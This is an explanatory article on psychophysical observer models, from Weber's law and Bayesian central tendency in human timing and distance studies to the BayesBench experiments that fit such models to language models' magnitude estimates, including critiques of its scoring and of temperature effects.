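# Fitting psychophysical observer models to language models: what responses reveal about internal strategies

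## How psychophysics infers a strategy from responses

Psychophysics measures how judgements depend on physical quantities such as length, weight, brightness and duration. Gustav Fechner founded the field in 1860, hoping to find laws of sensation as exact as those of physics. In the 2020s researchers began to apply its methods to large language models. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which language models estimate lengths, locations, distances and durations, as human volunteers have done for decades.

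Psychophysical methods suit subjects whose inner workings can't be observed directly. In a typical trial, a person sees a line on a screen and estimates its length. The experimenter knows the line's length and the person's answer, but not how the person arrived at it. A single trial therefore reveals very little about the cause of an error, since an answer of 7 cm for an 8 cm line could come from poor eyesight or from a habit of guessing low. Over several hundred trials, researchers can tell the two causes apart, because poor eyesight scatters the answers and a habit of guessing low shifts them all in one direction. Researchers make this reasoning exact with an observer model, a mathematical account of how a subject turns a stimulus into a response, with parameters fitted to data. They fit several such models to the same responses and check which of them reproduces the pattern.

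### Regularities in human judgement

Suppose a person compares a series of lines with a 10 cm standard and answers "longer" or "shorter" each time. People do not switch from one answer to the other at a sharp boundary. A line of 9.5 cm might draw the answer "longer" on 16% of trials, a line of 10 cm on 50%, one of 10.5 cm on 84% and one of 11 cm on 98%. The curve through these points is the psychometric function, which relates stimulus strength to the probability of a given response. The invented numbers here follow a common choice of curve, the cumulative Gaussian:

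P("longer") = Φ((s − c) / σ)

In this formula, s is the length of the line, c (here 10 cm) is the length at which both answers are equally likely, σ (here 0.5 cm) sets the steepness, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A steep curve means the person can distinguish small differences in length. A sideways shift is harder to interpret because the person may see lengths wrongly or may prefer one of the answers. Signal detection theory addresses this problem by separating sensitivity from the criterion for answering.

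Weber's law concerns how discrimination changes with size. In the early 19th century Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest difference people notice between two stimuli is roughly proportional to the stimulus itself. Petzschner (2012), in *Magnitude Estimation in Humans*, illustrates it with weights: a person who holds 10 g notices at once when someone adds 5 g, but the same 5 g on top of 1 kg goes unnoticed. As a formula,

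ΔI / I = k

where I is the magnitude, ΔI the just-noticeable difference and k the Weber fraction. With a Weber fraction of 0.02, the just-noticeable difference is 0.2 g at 10 g and 20 g at 1 kg. Repeated judgements of one stimulus show a related pattern, in that their standard deviation grows in proportion to their mean. Either the noise really does grow with the magnitude, or the mind represents magnitudes on a logarithmic scale, which squeezes large values together. Petzschner regards the choice between these explanations as unresolved.

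Central tendency is the pull of estimates toward the middle of the stimulus range. If the lines in a session run from 2 to 10 cm, a person might on average call a 3 cm line 3.6 cm and a 9 cm line 8.4 cm, while judging 6 cm correctly. Harry Hollingworth described the effect in 1910 for time, weight, force, area and angle. For durations it is also called Vierordt's law, and *Context-specific and context-invariant computations of interval timing* notes that its mechanism remained unexplained for more than a century. Central tendency can make experiments appear to contradict each other. Petzschner points to two studies of walking in which participants had to reproduce a distance of 10 m. They were accurate in one study and fell 2 m short in the other. The main difference between the studies was the range of distances tested.

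### The Bayesian observer

A short calculation shows why an observer who wants small errors should exhibit central tendency, even though it looks like a defect.

Let s be the true stimulus. The observer has no direct access to s, only to an internal reading m, which equals s plus Gaussian measurement noise with variance σₘ². The observer also has an expectation from before the stimulus appeared: values of s cluster around a mean μ with variance σₚ². This expectation is the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two into a probability for each possible stimulus, given the reading:

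p(s | m) ∝ p(m | s) · p(s)

Both factors on the right are Gaussian, so their product is the exponential of

−(m − s)² / 2σₘ² − (s − μ)² / 2σₚ²

Multiplying out the squares and keeping only the terms that contain s gives

−½ (1/σₘ² + 1/σₚ²) s² + (m/σₘ² + μ/σₚ²) s

This is a downward-opening parabola in s, which makes the result another Gaussian. Its peak lies where the slope is zero:

ŝ = (m/σₘ² + μ/σₚ²) / (1/σₘ² + 1/σₚ²)

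One divided by a variance is a precision, a measure of reliability. The best estimate ŝ is therefore an average of the reading and the prior mean, each weighted by its precision. If w stands for the prior weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the prior, then

w = (1/σₚ²) / (1/σₘ² + 1/σₚ²) and ŝ = (1 − w) m + w μ

With a stimulus of 0.8, a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior weight of 0.3, an exact reading gives an estimate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. If noise pushes the reading up to 0.9, the estimate is 0.78.

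Standard deviations of 0.1 for the measurement and about 0.153 for the prior produce this weight. With those values, an observer who reports the raw reading has a mean squared error of 0.010 at every stimulus. The Bayesian observer's error at 0.8 is larger, 0.013, because the pull toward 0.5 adds a bias of −0.09 that outweighs the reduction in scatter. At 0.5 its error is only 0.0049. Averaged over all the stimuli the prior describes, its error is 0.007, or 30% less than for the raw reading, because most of the stimuli are near the middle of the range.

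For a fixed stimulus s, the average error is w(μ − s), which is positive below the prior mean and negative above it. This pattern is called central tendency. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives the same expression in terms of the weight on the stimulus, 1 − w. A researcher can use it to estimate w from the responses. A plot of average response against stimulus should be a straight line with slope 1 − w that crosses the line of correct answers at μ, so a slope of 0.7 implies a prior weight of 0.3. But the slope determines only the ratio of the two variances, since doubling both standard deviations leaves the line unchanged. Estimating their sizes also requires the scatter of the responses, whose variance is (1 − w)²σₘ² plus the variance of any response noise, the random error added after the estimate, when the subject produces the answer.

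The formula also predicts that a less reliable reading should strengthen the pull, and human data largely agree. The textbook cites experiments in which central tendency grew when the stimulus appeared more briefly, when a delay came before the judgement, or when the experimenters added noise to the stimulus. It also cites cases where judgements move away from the prior. For example, people who lift two objects of equal mass judge the smaller one to be heavier, although larger objects usually weigh more. The textbook argues that such repulsion is compatible with Bayesian inference under certain assumptions about how the brain encodes magnitudes. This may well be right, but with enough freedom in the encoding, both attraction and repulsion count as Bayesian, so calling a judgement Bayesian rules out much less.

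### Reproducing time intervals

Mehrdad Jazayeri and Michael Shadlen published an influential application of this approach in 2010. In their task, two brief flashes marked an interval, and the participant then had to press a key after the same amount of time had passed again. In separate sessions, six people reproduced intervals from one of three ranges, 494 to 847 milliseconds, 671 to 1,023, or 847 to 1,200, with eleven equally likely values in each. The ranges overlapped deliberately. An interval of 847 milliseconds was the longest in one session, in the middle of the range in another, and the shortest in a third, so any change in the response to it had to come from the context. The researchers collected the main data only after each person's performance had settled, typically after about 500 practice trials.

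Responses were biased toward the middle of whichever range was in use, more so for long intervals than for short ones. A Bayesian observer would show the same bias if its measurements of long intervals were noisier, as Weber's law implies.

Petzschner credits the study with showing that a Bayesian observer can account for these effects. Jazayeri and Shadlen built a model with three stages: a noisy measurement of the interval, a fixed rule that turns the measurement into an estimate, and a noisy key press. The standard deviation of both kinds of noise grew in proportion to the interval. They then compared different rules for the middle stage. A maximum-likelihood observer picks the interval that best explains the measurement and ignores the prior. A maximum a posteriori observer takes the peak of the distribution that combines the prior with the measurement, and a Bayes least-squares observer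 takes its mean. The peak and mean would coincide for a Gaussian prior, but they differ here because the prior was flat with hard edges. The peak follows the measurement to the end of the range and then stays there, while the mean bends gradually toward the centre, starting well inside the range.

Each version had the same two free parameters, one for each source of noise, so none had an advantage in flexibility. The data do not include the measurement or the estimate, so the researchers averaged over every value the measurement could have taken, weighting each by its probability. This gives the probability of each key press given the interval, and a computer can then search for the two noise levels that make the full set of recorded presses most probable.

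To compare the fitted observers with the people, Jazayeri and Shadlen split the mean squared error into the variance of the responses and the square of their bias. An observer with consistent but biased responses can have the same overall error as one with unbiased but variable responses. The maximum-likelihood observer failed because nothing in it depends on the range. The maximum a posteriori observer showed too little bias and too much variance for all six people. The least-squares observer matched both quantities. Jazayeri and Shadlen acknowledged that the maximum a posteriori observer and a variety of other Bayesian models would have done as well if they had looked only at average responses. For anyone fitting such models, the most useful lesson of the study is probably that response variability distinguished models that average responses could not.

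Two further checks support the result. Parameters fitted only to the short and long ranges also captured behaviour in the intermediate range. Noise that grows with the interval fitted better than constant noise on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score of fit that penalises each additional free parameter, with lower scores being better. A version with constant measurement noise did worse for all six people, and one with constant noise in the key press did worse for five. However, the model took the experimenters' range as the prior, and participants may have had different expectations. Participants also saw a green signal when they came close enough, which may have shaped the rule they adopted.

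### Reproducing distances and turns

A model with a fixed prior does not explain where the prior comes from. Petzschner and Glasauer studied this question in 2011 using path integration, the ability to keep track of one's own movement without landmarks. Fourteen volunteers used a joystick to move through a virtual stone desert. The program stopped them after a certain distance, and they then had to travel the same distance again and press a button. Their speed changed randomly by up to 60% between the two legs so that they could not rely on timing. The distances ranged from 1 to 10, 5 to 14 or 10 to 19 virtual metres. In other sessions, the same people reproduced turns of 10 to 180 degrees. Participants received feedback only in the first 20 of the 200 trials in each session.

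The pattern resembled the one for time. Responses leaned toward the centre of the range, more strongly in ranges with larger values, and their scatter increased with the average response. Eleven of the 14 participants responded differently to the same distance depending on the range it came from, and all 14 did so for turns.

Petzschner and Glasauer placed the precision-weighted average on a logarithmic scale, following Fechner. An average of logarithms becomes a product of powers when one converts it back into metres:

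estimate = (prior distance)^w × (measured distance)^(1 − w)

The full version also includes a constant factor, which was close to one in the group fits. With a prior weight of 0.34, a measured distance of 10 m gives an estimate of about 8.2 m when the prior is centred at 5.5 m, the middle of the short range, and about 11.3 m when it is centred at 14.5 m, the middle of the long range.

They fitted two variants. In one, the prior stayed at the mean of the range throughout. In the other, the observer began a session knowing nothing of the range and revised the prior after every trial by means of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts:

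new prior mean = (1 − k) × old prior mean + k × current measurement

The gain k lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the observer expects the prior to drift a lot between trials and low when the measurements are noisy. Across the group, the prior weight was 0.40 for both distances and turns with the fixed prior, and 0.34 for distances and 0.33 for turns with the updated prior. Individuals varied widely, from about 0.14 to 0.62, but those who relied heavily on the prior for distances tended to do so for turns as well (a correlation of 0.76). This correlation may reflect a stable trait, or it may arise because both tasks used the same visual display, with similar reliability.

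Both variants explained 97% of the variation in average responses for distances and 98% for turns, and the fits to individuals did not differ significantly. Petzschner and Glasauer preferred the updating prior because the researcher does not have to specify the range, and because it followed small irregularities in the data. The argument from simplicity is reasonable, but they had fitted both variants to average responses, which reveal little about effects of trial order. *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases* reanalysed the same data for sequential dependence, the carry-over from one trial into the next. The carry-over was modest, about 0.10 for distances and 0.12 for turns, and neither variant reproduced it adequately. So a model can explain nearly all the variation in the averages and still be wrong about how the subject uses the previous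 trial.

### Levels of explanation

Whether such a model describes what goes on in the head depends on the kind of description. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr used a cash register as an example. It computes addition because addition fits our rules for combining prices, such as the rule that the order of the goods should not change the bill. Its algorithm might be to add the digits from right to left and carry. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm, though the physical implementation is very different.

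A Bayesian observer belongs mainly to the computational level, where *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places Bayesian models of cognition. Marr tied psychophysics more directly to the algorithmic level, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. The two positions are compatible. The precision-weighted average specifies which estimate should follow from which reading, but many procedures could produce that estimate. Jazayeri and Shadlen made this point about their own result. The brain might hold a prior and a likelihood and multiply them, or it might have learned which response goes with which measurement without storing a prior, and their data fit both possibilities. Other parts of an observer model, such as the order in which noise enters or the revision of the prior after each trial, do make claims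 about steps. Those claims need their own evidence, and no part of the model describes the implementation level.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network that processes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ku and colleagues describe its basic training task as predicting the next token in a text from the tokens before it. When a user sends a question, software splits it into tokens and adds them to those from earlier in the conversation to form the context. The network's connection weights ordinarily stay fixed during use, so earlier trials of an experiment can affect a later answer only if they are in the context.

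The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises the list for every token in the light of the tokens that precede it. The lists are the network's internal states. From the final one the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a simple formula turns the scores into probabilities:

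P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples its next token. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt yields the same answer apart from small numerical irregularities in the hardware. The software appends the chosen token to the context and runs the network again to produce the next one. A number such as 0.71 may take several tokens, in which case the first digits are fixed before the network computes the last. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that text becomes part of the context.

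Training on text affects the numerical answers a language model gives. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. Such a preference for common numbers is unrelated to the range of stimuli in an experiment, but researchers fitting an observer model could easily mistake it for a prior.

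## A magnitude-estimation experiment on language models, step by step

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, by Julian Ma, Jun Wang and Zafeirios Fountas, turns the human procedure into BayesBench, a benchmark for language models. A model receives a series of stimuli from a known range and gives a number for each. The researchers then fit several observer models to those numbers. A different benchmark with the same name, described in *BayesBench* by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), measures how language models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives over several turns of a conversation.

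### Tasks and prompts

BayesBench has four tasks. In the marker task, the language model receives a line with a red marker on it and gives the marker's position as a number from 0 to 1. In the line task, it gives the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one. In the maze task, it gives the straight-line distance between the start and end of a winding path that never crosses itself. In the duration task, it reads an excerpt from a meeting transcript and estimates how long the conversation lasted.

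The duration task exists only as text. The other three come as text, as an image, or as both. The text versions of the marker and line tasks draw the lines in typed characters, with a 0 for the marker, and the text version of the maze task describes the path in words. A subject can solve all three text versions by arithmetic. If the 0 is the twelfth of 40 characters, the marker is at 0.3. If a path goes 3 units east, 2 north and 1 east, its ends are √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 units apart. A subject that calculates correctly makes no errors, so there is no central tendency to explain.

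Ma and colleagues wanted to study implicit strategies rather than worked calculations, so their system prompt, which precedes the questions, assigns a role such as line-length ratio estimator and asks for the final number without any reasoning. They also switched off the models' optional reasoning modes. Reasoning cannot be switched off in OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, so they ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. They discarded answers that were not in the required form.

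The temperature was 0.7 throughout, so answers to the same prompt can vary between runs. It is debatable whether this sampling should count as noise in the subject.

### Sessions and trial history

Each task has a short, a medium and a long session. The stimuli in each session are spread evenly over a range, and the three ranges overlap, as in Jazayeri and Shadlen's timing study. *Combining Symbolic Cues with Sensory Input and Prior Experience* (Petzschner, Maier and Glasauer, 2012) used a similar arrangement, in which twenty volunteers reproduced distances of 5 to 13 metres in one block of trials and 11 to 19 metres in the next. As a control, they also reproduced the same distances in a single mixed series covering the full range.

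A language model has no access to earlier trials outside its context, so Ma and colleagues included a history of the most recent stimuli and the language model's own answers in each prompt. In separate conditions, they shortened this history to three trials or lengthened it to 20. The range of stimuli in a session can affect the language model's answers only through this history.

Unlike human memory, the history stays exact until a trial drops out of the window. If a language model answers 0.6 for a marker at 0.7, that error is in the prompt on the next trial, so later answers can shift toward the earlier stimuli, the earlier answers or both.

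### Three observers

Let sₜ be the stimulus on trial t, yₜ the language model's answer and ŝₜ the estimate that an observer model predicts. All three observers treat the answer as the estimate plus Gaussian response noise with variance σᵣ²:

yₜ ~ N(ŝₜ, σᵣ²)

They differ in how the estimate arises. For the linear observer,

ŝₜ = a sₜ + b

where a is the slope and b a constant offset. Ma and colleagues included it to represent habits that need no probabilities, such as leaning toward a favourite number or always adding a little. With a slope of 0.7 and an offset of 0.15, a marker at 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.71.

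The static Bayesian observer averages the stimulus with a fixed prior mean μₚ:

ŝₜ = (1 − w) sₜ + w μₚ, with w = τₚ / (τₛ + τₚ)

Here τₛ is the precision of the measurement, τₚ is the precision of the prior, and w is the prior weight. With w = 0.3 and a prior mean of 0.5, this gives the same straight line as the linear example.

This version is simpler than the observer Jazayeri and Shadlen fitted to human timing because it uses the stimulus itself instead of a noisy measurement of it. Measurement noise affects only the weight given to the prior, and all scatter in the answers counts as response noise. The scatter therefore can't help determine how noisy the measurement was, and only the ratio of the two precisions affects the fit. The straight line also implies a bell-shaped prior, but the stimuli were spread evenly between hard limits. A prior that matched them would produce the curve of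 Jazayeri and Shadlen's least-squares observer.

The sequential Bayesian observer is a Kalman filter, like the updating prior that Petzschner and Glasauer fitted to human distance estimates. It starts each trial with an expectation μₜ and a variance Pₜ, which expresses how uncertain that expectation is. Four equations take it from one trial to the next:

kₜ = Pₜ / (Pₜ + r)

ŝₜ = μₜ + kₜ (sₜ − μₜ)

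μₜ₊₁ = ŝₜ

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − kₜ) Pₜ + q

The first equation gives the gain kₜ, the share of the estimate that comes from the current stimulus, where r is the variance of the measurement noise. The prior weight on that trial is 1 − kₜ. The second equation moves the estimate a fraction kₜ of the way from the expectation to the stimulus. The third makes this estimate the expectation for the next trial. The fourth updates the uncertainty, which falls with each measurement and then rises by q, the process noise, because the observer believes the stimulus may change between trials. Multiplying P, r and q by the same factor leaves every gain unchanged, so the answers again determine only the ratios between them.

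The static and sequential observers have different beliefs about how stimuli are generated. In *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases*, Glasauer and Shi compare the static belief to a lottery, in which each draw is independent of the last, and the sequential belief to the weather, where today's temperature helps predict tomorrow's. The static belief better describes a session with randomly drawn stimuli, so a subject who follows the sequential observer in that session is making sound inferences from a false assumption.

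### Four trials with the sequential observer

Suppose the observer expects 0.5, with a variance of 0.04, before the first marker appears. Let r be 0.04 and q be 0.01. The markers appear at 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4.

On the first trial the gain is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5, so the estimate moves halfway from 0.5 to 0.8, to 0.65. The variance falls to 0.02, and the process noise raises it to 0.03 for the second trial. The gain is now 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.04) = 0.43, and the estimate moves 43% of the way from 0.65 to 0.4. The remaining trials follow the same steps.

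| Trial | Stimulus | Expectation | Variance before | Gain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.0400 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.0300 | 0.429 | 0.543 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.543 | 0.0271 | 0.404 | 0.364 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.364 | 0.0262 | 0.395 | 0.378 |

The sequential observer estimates the marker at 0.4 as 0.54 on the second trial, after a high marker, and as 0.38 on the fourth, after a low one. A static observer with a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior weight of 0.6 would estimate 0.46 both times. The sequential observer's estimate on the fourth trial is farther from the middle of the line than the marker is, which never happens with the static observer.

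With these settings the gain settles at about 0.39. Once it is constant, substituting each estimate into the next shows how far back the influence of a stimulus reaches:

ŝₜ = k sₜ + k(1 − k) sₜ₋₁ + k(1 − k)² sₜ₋₂ + …

The current stimulus has a weight of 0.39, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that 0.15. Earlier stimuli average out near the middle of the range, so the estimates also show central tendency, even though the observer never stores the range. Thurley (2016), in *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference*, argues that this kind of updating can explain both central tendency in people and its dependence on the range.

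The formula links two quantities that a researcher can measure separately. If the central tendency is c, which equals 1 − k, the carry-over from the previous stimulus must be c(1 − c). A static observer has no carry-over. Glasauer and Shi tested both predictions on 14 people who each reproduced 400 durations between 0.4 and 1.9 seconds. The average carry-over was 0.107, clearly above zero but 0.113 below what the sequential observer predicts. They then built an intermediate observer that assumes each stimulus comes from a distribution whose mean drifts slowly. On held-out trials, this observer predicted eight of the 14 people best, while the static one was sufficient for the other six.

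BayesBench includes only the two extremes. If a language model carries over a little from one trial to the next, as most people do, neither Bayesian observer will describe it well, and one may fit only slightly better than the other.

### Logarithmic and gain variants

Ma and colleagues also fitted variants of these observers. The logarithmic variants use log(s + ε) instead of s, where ε is a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. With a prior weight of 0.3 and a prior centred on 0.5, the ordinary static observer turns a stimulus of 0.1 into 0.22 and one of 0.9 into 0.78. The logarithmic version gives 0.16 and 0.75. Its answers are pulled less towards the prior at the low end and slightly more at the high end, so the relation between stimulus and answer is curved.

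The gain variants apply only to the Bayesian observers. They rescale the finished estimate before the answer:

ŝ′ₜ = g ŝₜ + δ

where g is a positive factor and δ an offset. This allows for a subject that combines the evidence correctly but reports it on a miscalibrated scale. The linear observer already has a free slope and offset and doesn't need the extra step. The cost of the added freedom is that the prior weight becomes hard to interpret. A slope of 0.7 could come from a prior weight of 0.3 with no rescaling, or from a prior weight of 0.2 with a gain of 0.875.

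### Scoring the fits

As with the human data, fitting means searching for the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable. The quantity to maximise is the likelihood, the product of the answers' probability densities over all trials. With Gaussian response noise, its logarithm is

ln L = −(n/2) ln(2πσᵣ²) − Σ (yₜ − ŝₜ)² / 2σᵣ²

where n is the number of trials. The best value of σᵣ² is the average squared difference between answers and estimates. Substituting it simplifies the AIC, which is twice the number of parameters p minus twice ln L, to

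AIC = n ln(average squared difference) + 2p + constant

With 100 trials, an extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it reduces the average squared difference by more than about 2%. A 10% reduction lowers the AIC by 8.5.

Ma and colleagues then combined the AIC values into one measure of whether a language model is Bayesian, using a procedure they call factor evidence, which compares only the best variants in each family. Summing the support for all variants would favour the larger family, and averaging it would penalise a family for its weak variants. The procedure first converts each AIC into a relative likelihood, exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the difference from the lowest AIC. It then groups the variants by whether they include scaling of the kind Weber's law implies, and picks the best Bayesian and the best non-Bayesian variant in each group. Finally, it averages the likelihoods of the selected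 Bayesian variants across the two groups, does the same for the non-Bayesian ones, and reports the Bayesian share of the total.

A case with invented AIC values shows the arithmetic:

| Group | Best Bayesian AIC | Best non-Bayesian AIC | Relative likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Weber scaling | 100 | 103 | 1 and 0.223 |
| With Weber scaling | 110 | 108 | 0.007 and 0.018 |

The Bayesian average is 0.503 and the non-Bayesian average is 0.121, so the factor evidence is 0.503 / 0.624, or 81%. The two groups nominally count equally, but the non-Bayesian group hardly affects the result because relative likelihoods shrink exponentially as the AIC rises.

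One weakness of the procedure is that the Bayesian side can use static, sequential and gain variants in each group, while the non-Bayesian side has only the linear observer. AIC penalizes extra parameters but not extra variants. Since the static Bayesian and linear observers predict the same lines, factor evidence well above 50% for the Bayesian side probably comes mostly from the sequential variants. It is then evidence that the answers depend on earlier trials, a narrower finding than the label "Bayesian" suggests. Another weakness is that factor evidence only compares the observers with each other. In the example with 100 trials and only one group, a 10% reduction in squared error is enough for factor evidence of nearly 99%, even if both observers describe the answers badly.

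### Results for nine language models

The nine language models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, Mistral 24B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Phi 4 Multimodal and Gemma 3 4B. They ranged from small models with published weights to large commercial ones, and newer models have since replaced them all.

Ma and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing a subject's root-mean-square error by that of a guesser who always names the middle of the range. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means the subject did no better than that guesser. A subject with no noise and a prior weight of 0.3 on the middle of the range would score 0.3, so the measure reflects bias as well as scatter.

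Most of the language models made smaller errors with text than with images, except on the maze task, presumably because its text version is a long description that is hard to turn into a distance without intermediate steps. GPT-5 Mini, however, solved the maze task almost perfectly from text, with an error of 0.01, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the reasoning they couldn't switch off. Its error with maze images was 0.2, still the lowest of the nine. Supplying text and image together did not reliably reduce errors. Llama-4 Maverick did best with both inputs on all three tasks that allow it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so on two.

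For comparison, human volunteers did the tasks on a website, using their own phones or computers. GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o matched or beat them on overall error. Screens and viewing conditions must have varied, so this baseline is only a rough reference, and Ma and colleagues treat it as one.

The errors could look very human. On the line task, Llama-4 Maverick's answers leaned toward the middle of each session's range, and the static Bayesian observer described them best. Ma and colleagues print these answers beside a similar plot of human data adapted from Thurley.

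Across tasks, the factor evidence for Bayesian behaviour was higher for images than for text. This may be because images are harder for these models to read, which makes the measurement less precise and gives the prior more weight. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most of the models found the text harder in the maze task. The models may also count or calculate some of their answers when the input is typed characters, which would leave little for an observer model to explain.

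More accurate language models also tended to show stronger evidence of Bayesian behaviour, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the exception. This link does not follow from the definitions. A perfectly accurate subject has a slope of 1 and no bias, so the linear observer fits it completely and nothing favours a Bayesian one. An erratic subject's answers have no pattern for any observer to fit. The correlation might mean that capable models make better use of the trial history, or only that their answers are orderly enough for the fits to distinguish between observers. Nine models from seven developers are too few to tell which. The error bars are also narrow because they cover only 68% of the values from 30 rounds of resampling, so small differences between models mean little.

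Ma and colleagues use the prior weight from these fits only as a baseline. They then check whether it moves in the predicted direction when they blur the images or change the prompt, and summarise the results in a Bayesian Consistency Score.

### Extensions to newer models

Three studies from 2026 extend BayesBench or examine related behaviour, but they don't replicate it because none repeats the three-session design.

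Trial history may not be the only source of central tendency. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests 15 small language models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities spanning many orders of magnitude. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. On a logarithmic scale, the signed error fell by 0.21 to 0.48 for each tenfold increase in the true answer, and the typical crossing point from overestimation to underestimation was about two million. With a slope of −0.3, a quantity of 1,000 would on average receive an estimate of roughly 10,000. These were first-round estimates of separate items, with no session of similar stimuli to supply a prior. A language model can thus have a preferred magnitude that comes from its training or its habits of answering. Such a preference could also produce a pull toward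 the middle of one range in BayesBench. The overlapping sessions help distinguish it from an effect of trial history, since the preferred magnitude would not move with the range.

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, which cites BayesBench, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested six vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-8B, on a marker task they developed. An image showed the marker as a blob on a ruled line, and a sentence gave an interval for its position. On the critical trials, the positions indicated by the image and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10, so the model's answer showed how much weight it gave each. All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable relative to the sentence, but they adjusted less than an ideal observer would.

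The individual answers complicate this result, because between 39% and 78% of them were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. Suppose the midpoint is 0.50 and the image shows 0.60. A subject that blends the two with a weight of 0.3 on the image answers 0.53 every time. A subject that copies the sentence on 70% of trials and reads the image on the rest also averages 0.53, but it never gives that answer. An observer model with Gaussian response noise would fit both subjects with the same weight on the image and the second with more noise. Researchers who fit such observer models to language models should check the distribution of individual answers before interpreting a fitted weight as blending.

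Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, moved from magnitudes to questions with two candidate answers. A passage might describe a grey sky while the photograph shows a blue one. They tested four models, among them Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, on 2,765 such conflicts. Instead of collecting sampled answers, they computed each model's preference from the probabilities it assigned to the two candidates, which removes the randomness that temperature adds. Their observer predicts the preference, in log-odds, as

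preference = π₀ + βₜ eₜ + βᵥ eᵥ

where π₀ is the preference from the question alone, eₜ and eᵥ are the shifts that the text and the image each produce on their own, and βₜ and βᵥ are the two fitted weights.

They fitted the weights to conditions in which at most one source was degraded, by blurring the image or replacing words in the passage. They then predicted the preferences on new examples with both sources degraded. The observer explained 80% to 86% of the variance for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. This test is stricter than the one in BayesBench, which uses AIC to compare observers on the same answers used to fit them. However, it involves a different kind of judgement and no trial history, so it does not show whether newer models would still have the session effects that Ma and colleagues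 found.

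## What the method assumes about its subject

Observer models for human data assume that the subject's senses are noisy, that memory is imperfect, and that each volunteer is a different person who doesn't know what result to expect. Psychologists rarely need to defend these assumptions. With a language model, whether they hold depends largely on choices made by the experimenter or the company that runs the model, and those choices can change the fitted parameters.

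### Noise

A person who sees the same line twice forms two slightly different internal readings, because the nervous system is noisy. A language model has almost no noise of this kind, because its forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into token scores, is nearly deterministic. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, a server that receives the same set of requests returns exactly the same results. In practice the number of simultaneous requests varies, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. The company sent the same prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and received 80 different texts, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. With software that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

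In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on token probabilities in four small models, with 50 runs per configuration. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The larger variations occurred where several tokens had similar probabilities, as often happens when a model has to guess a number. Numerical noise is therefore not quite negligible in psychophysics, but sampling usually produces far more scatter.

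Suppose a marker is at 0.8 and a language model answers to one decimal place, using a single token for each answer. The first row of the table gives invented probabilities at temperature 1. The other rows follow from the temperature formula, which is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

| Temperature | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
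|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 7.5% | 20.8% | 67.5% | 3.3% | 0.765 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 45% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 18.5% | 23.8% | 32.0% | 15.1% | 0.72 | 0.122 |

Only the sampler changes between rows, while the stimulus, prompt and token scores stay the same. A researcher who mistook the scatter for measurement noise would wrongly conclude that the subject's perception had become less precise. The mean answer also moves toward the middle, because the distribution has its longer tail on that side. With a prior mean of 0.5, the four means imply prior weights of 0, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.26. The weights fitted in BayesBench may therefore partly reflect its temperature of 0.7. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found across 168,000 trials that temperature can change the answer itself, not just how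 cautious the subject is.

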